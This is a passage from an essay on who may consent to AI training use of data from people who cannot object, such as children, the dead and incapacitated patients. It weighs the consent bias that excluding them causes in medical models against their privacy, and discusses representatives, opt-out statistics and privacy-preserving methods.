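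English trusts have long had beneficiaries who are babies or not yet born. These people cannot choose their trustees, so the courts supervise the trustees for them. A data trust needs somebody to put the data rights in, and people who cannot object usually cannot join either. A law could enrol them automatically, much as the revised Google Books settlement would have put a trustee in charge of unclaimed works. The trustee would then be a public guardian whose authority came from parliament rather than from the trust's members. Data trusts have so far produced little beyond pilot projects.

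A citizens' jury brings together randomly chosen people, usually a few dozen, who hear from experts and make recommendations. NHS England has used similar public deliberation on patient data. Toddlers and the dead can't serve on a jury, but every juror was once a child and will eventually die, which gives them some reason to take both groups seriously when they recommend a default rule. But jurors may also be more willing to allow the use of other people's data because they stand to benefit from better models, while the dead do not. The organisers decide what question the jury considers, and the government can ignore its recommendations.

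### Who can overrule the representative?

| Representative | Source of authority | Who can stop or overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer or privacy group | EU and national law | Courts, and the government that approved it |
| Claimant in an English representative action | A court rule on shared interests | The judge |
| Privacy ombudsman | Appointment on a court's order | The judge, who can ignore the advice |
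| State attorney general | Usually election | Voters and courts |
| Indigenous community body | Custom, kinship and sometimes law | The community, under its own rules |
| Data trustee | The people who join | Members and courts |
| Citizens' jury | Random selection | Whoever convened it |

Young children and the dead cannot overrule any of these representatives. If Pitkin is right, the attorneys general in the Character.AI case acted as the children's guardians, not as their representatives. This distinction matters because voters can remove a politician who ignores them, but a young child cannot remove a neglectful guardian, so someone else has to supervise the guardian.

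The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein uses the term "surrogate accountability" for cases where a third party holds the powerful to account on behalf of people who cannot do it themselves. Parents can do this for their children by voting against an attorney general who lets a company sell children's chats. The dead have weaker surrogates, because their relatives may have interests of their own, and a missing user may have nobody who remembers them. For these groups, a judge or regulator should have to approve what the representative agrees to, and publish the reasons so that others can challenge them.

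A representative whom nobody chose should have more power to refuse than to consent, as should a relative acting as a proxy. The case is stronger for the representative, because people who are wary of letting a relative enrol them in research would presumably trust a stranger even less.

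## What is lost when their data are left out?

A representative who is wary of consenting could keep everyone who cannot object out of every training set. Nobody would then have to guess what Kate or Frank would have wanted. In medicine, though, this would leave such people poorly represented in the data, and the resulting models would work worse for patients like them.

### How missing patients distort a model

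Consent bias is the error that occurs when people who allow a use of their data differ from those who do not. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which heart failure patients will die within a year. It asks 1,000 patients for permission to use their records and follows what happens to them. Of these, 800 agree, and the other 200, most of whom have dementia or are too ill to reply, do not answer.

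| Patients | Number | Deaths within a year | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Gave no answer | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A model trained only on patients who agreed would estimate the average risk at 5 per cent. For the 200 patients left out, it would predict about 10 deaths instead of 60, so doctors who trusted it might send home the people in most danger.

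The hospital could correct for some of this. If the missing patients died more often only because they were older, and enough other old patients agreed to be included, the model could still learn the right risk for each age. But if dementia itself raises the risk and the data include nobody with dementia, the hospital has nothing it can use to correct the model.

Leaving people out of the data can also make two unrelated things look linked. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) simulated ten million people in whom anxiety and a rare cancer were unrelated. If opting out depended on only one of the two conditions, the analysis still correctly showed no link, though with less precision. If it depended on both, a researcher could find a false link, and patients with anxiety might worry about cancer needlessly.

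### Who agrees, and who is never asked

The best comparison of opt-in and opt-out rules comes from South Australia, where researchers randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to one or the other when seeking consent to link their babies' vaccination and hospital records. Only 21 per cent of the opt-in group opted in, while 96 per cent of the opt-out group stayed in. Mothers who opted in were older, better educated and richer than those who did not, and the researchers found no such differences in the opt-out group. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviews 15 studies, including this one.

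Another of these studies examined a breast cancer register in New Zealand. Among patients without recorded consent, 13 per cent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3 per cent of those who had consented. More than a quarter of patients aged 80 and over were missing. The register did not distinguish patients who had refused from those whom no doctor had asked, so some of the sickest may have been left out without having a choice.

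Asking for consent can also over-represent sick people. In *Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent*, Brütting, Moser and colleagues (2025) studied a German practice that asked patients for consent during visits. They found that 76 per cent of those who agreed had a chronic illness, compared with 52 per cent of other patients. Sick people visit more often, so staff had more chances to ask them. Even so, people aged 80 and over made up only about 5 per cent of those who agreed, compared with about 10 per cent of other patients.

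Emergency studies that require consent can lose far more patients because researchers can't reach anyone to decide than because someone refuses. *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* describes two studies of critically ill patients, many of them injured in assaults or car crashes, in which researchers sought consent up to seven days after enrolment. Of 291 families or patients, five refused. An ethics board waived consent for another 34 patients; researchers could request a waiver if they failed to reach anyone who could decide. Researchers were also more likely to obtain consent for patients who survived, so without the waiver the studies would have excluded a disproportionate number of those who died.

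An opt-out keeps a dataset more complete partly by including people who would refuse if asked. At a Dutch hospital, fewer than 1 per cent of patients withdrew under an opt-out, according to *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data*. When staff began asking patients directly, nearly 11 per cent refused.

### What the NHS opt-out removes

The national data opt-out has probably done little damage to most large studies so far. By November 2024, 5.4 per cent of GP patients in England had opted out, according to NHS England. Tazare and colleagues imagined a study of ten million adults that looks for a 22 per cent rise in a rare cancer. With everyone included, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. That chance falls to 78 per cent if one person in twenty opts out at random, and to 71 per cent if one in five does.

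People do not opt out at random. In June 2021 the opt-out rate was 2.3 per cent in Doncaster and 11.4 per cent in Oldham, although Tazare and colleagues found no clear link between opt-out rates and area deprivation. NHS Digital, which then ran the opt-out, published hospital totals with and without the patients who had opted out, broken down by age, ethnicity and diagnosis. Researchers can use these totals to see that a group is missing, but not to determine whether the missing patients would have changed a particular study's result.

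The opt-out rate was 6.4 per cent among people in their thirties, but 1.4 per cent among children under ten and 2.8 per cent among people aged 90 and over. The registry therefore has more complete data on the people least able to opt out than on working-age adults.

Trying to exclude every objector can damage a dataset more than the objections themselves. OpenSAFELY, a secure platform for research on English GP records, has to honour type 1 opt-outs, which patients register at their practice. But the two main suppliers of GP software did not share their opt-out lists. If a patient moved to a practice that used the other supplier's software and then opted out, her old record would not show it. OpenSAFELY therefore decided to temporarily exclude the roughly 6.1 million people who had left a practice in one supplier's system since 2009 and not registered with another practice in it.

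Excluding patients who later moved away made past death rates look too high. Suppose a practice had 1,000 patients in 2009, ten of whom died that year, and 200 others later moved away. The true death rate was 1 per cent. If researchers exclude the 200, they count the same ten deaths among only 800 people, and the rate rises to 1.25 per cent. A shared list of opt-outs would have let researchers respect patients' wishes without excluding so many people.

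### Children's X-rays

Medical AI already has very little data on children. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, reviewed 180 public datasets. In those that reported enough information about age, less than 1 per cent of patients were children (4,558 of 489,743). There were about 302 CT images of adults for every one of a child.

Researchers trained models on adults' chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart, then tested them on healthy children aged ten and under. The younger the children, the more often the models wrongly reported a problem. A young child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so a model trained mostly on adults can classify a normal heart as enlarged.

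Newer models adapted to adults also do worse on children. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) adapted eight models to adults' chest X-rays and tested them on both age groups. Each score is the probability that a model ranks a patient with a given disease above one without it, so chance would give 50 per cent. The models scored about 92 per cent on adults and 78 per cent on children. Age may not explain the whole gap, because radiologists had also labelled the two datasets differently. But Inácio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adding children's X-rays without diagnoses to the training data raised a model's score on children from 89 to 96 per cent.

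Refused consent explains only a small part of why children's data are missing. Children are scanned less often than adults, and some large collections, such as UK Biobank, enrol only adults. Erdman and colleagues found eight datasets whose makers had reused older data and removed the patients' ages. Keeping them would let developers see at which ages a model fails, and labelling models trained on adults, as ACCEPT-AI recommends, would warn doctors about using them on children. Hospitals could also ask parents for permission to use scans inside a secure system, which would expose the child less than publishing the scans for anyone to download.

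Asking for consent again when a child grows up can also leave people out. *Opinions on contributing data to research studies*, a survey of adults with childhood-onset arthritis, warns that requiring new consent at 16 loses patients who are in remission or live in poorer areas. One respondent suggested offering them a chance to withdraw instead. That would keep the data more complete, but the parents' decision would still stand for anyone the researchers could not find.

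### Patients who died

If a hospital deleted the records of everyone who had died, a model trained on the remaining records could not learn to predict death. Every patient in those records would have survived, so the model would learn that no illness is fatal.

When data are only partly missing, the errors are subtler. Delphi-2M, a model that predicts future illnesses from a person's medical history, learned from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank. Most joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and because they had to be alive to join, the data contain no deaths before recruitment. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* explains that this distorts the model's estimates of mortality, and indirectly those for cancers and other diseases that kill many patients. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* notes that hospital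 records also often miss deaths, partly because sicker patients are more likely to drop out of contact, and that these missing deaths make survival look longer than it is.

People can agree while they are alive to research use of their data after death, as UK Biobank's volunteers did. Emergency patients often have no chance to give consent. In an intensive-care study of very old patients in 22 countries, England at first required full consent but later let researchers include patients who had died before giving it, according to *Consent is a confounding factor in a prospective observational study*.

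### Is there a duty to take part?

In *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) argue that such losses can justify research without consent. They use Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who ought to rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond, since he would only muddy his clothes. Similarly, they argue, patients ought to let researchers use their records if the risk is minimal and others could benefit greatly. They note that registrations at Hamburg's cancer registry fell by 70 per cent after consent became mandatory.

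Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, replies that the possibility of biased results cannot create a duty to take part. He adds that researchers can partly correct for bias, and that the people who consent can differ from the rest without this affecting a study's conclusions. He also considers harms other than leaks. In surveys he cites, 12 to 15 per cent of patients had withheld information from medical staff because they worried about the privacy of their records. In his view, an ethics committee cannot weigh all this for a patient because it does not know her values.

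Neither argument applies well to people who cannot object. A toddler has no duty to rescue anyone, so the pond example does not justify researchers' use of his records. Ploug wants each patient to decide according to her own values, but Kate may never be able to. If consent is indispensable and nobody may give it for her, she stays out of all such research, including research on learning disability.

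Much of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish leaving out a whole group from leaving out one of its members. Leaving out everyone with a learning disability could make a model useless for them, but leaving out one person would hardly change it unless she also had a very rare disease. The benefit to the group is therefore a good reason not to exclude it by default from carefully supervised medical research, but a poor reason to override one person's refusal or clear evidence that she would have refused.

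The public is divided on the use of de-identified records without consent. In three surveys covered by *Giving something back*, a review of attitudes in Britain and Ireland, between 49 and 84 per cent of respondents accepted it.

### Chatbots and image generators

The case for including data from people who cannot object is much weaker for general chatbots and image generators. Leaving Lena's birthday picture out of an image generator's training data does not put other children at risk of a wrong diagnosis. The model might draw children less convincingly, but that is partly an advantage, because people have used such models to make sexual deepfakes of children.

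Developers also have alternatives. They can buy photographs of children whose parents agreed to this use, and they don't need a dead person's private emails when they can train on books that dead authors wanted strangers to read.

Some of these data are hard to do without. Speech recognition that fails on children's voices excludes children from useful tools, and if a language has few living speakers, recordings of dead elders may be irreplaceable. But these needs are specific enough for a developer to ask parents or the community for the recordings it wants, so they do not justify scraping everything.

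### Can privacy-preserving methods replace permission?

Secure environments, such as the NHS system that holds Foresight, make it harder to lose or sell copies of records. They do not determine which projects are acceptable, or protect patients if a model that has memorised their histories is released. Lawmakers have not treated this security as a substitute for letting patients choose. OpenSAFELY still has to honour opt-outs. Brütting and colleagues note that the European Health Data Space also combines secure environments with an opt-out.

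Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model while keeping their records on site. Each hospital trains its own copy and sends only the parameter changes to a central computer, which averages them and returns the improved model for another round. *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis using general-purpose self-supervised representations* (2025) applies the method to chest X-rays. Federated learning could help children's hospitals that each have too few patients with a rare disease. But attackers can sometimes reconstruct training images from the parameter changes, and the finished model can still memorise data.

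Differential privacy limits how much any one person can affect the finished model. During training, the developer caps the influence of each person's data and adds random noise. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in whether they include Joan's records. For any set S of possible results, the training procedure M must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped, and in practice developers usually allow a tiny probability of exceeding the limit. If ε is 0.1, including Joan can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely. If ε is 8, including her can make a result up to nearly 3,000 times as likely, which gives her very little protection.

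With a strong guarantee, Joan's records barely affect the model, so the developer also loses almost nothing by respecting a refusal and leaving them out. But the noise tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, which may include the children and patients with rare diseases whom the developer wanted to help. The method also does not hide facts about groups, so an insurer could use what a model had learned about dementia against Joan even if it was never trained on her records.

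Synthetic data are invented records that follow the statistical patterns of real ones. Delphi-2M's developers used it to generate fictional medical histories and trained a second version only on those. That version scored 74 per cent on the measure used for the X-rays, three points below the original. The invented histories were no closer to the training data than the histories of real people left out of training. But the developers needed real records to make the invented ones, and using those records still raises the question of permission. Synthetic data also reproduce the gaps in the original data, including UK Biobank's missing deaths.

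None of these methods removes the need for permission, though some opt-outs, including the NHS's, don't apply to anonymised records. Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal ground to process personal records, even if only to anonymise them.

Lower risk should still count when an ethics committee decides whether medical research may go ahead without consent, but it does not help people who object to the purpose of the research. At the Dutch hospital, refusals were most common in reproductive medicine, probably because patients feared that researchers would use their eggs, sperm or embryos. The consent did not cover such research, but many patients still refused even after staff changed how they explained this.
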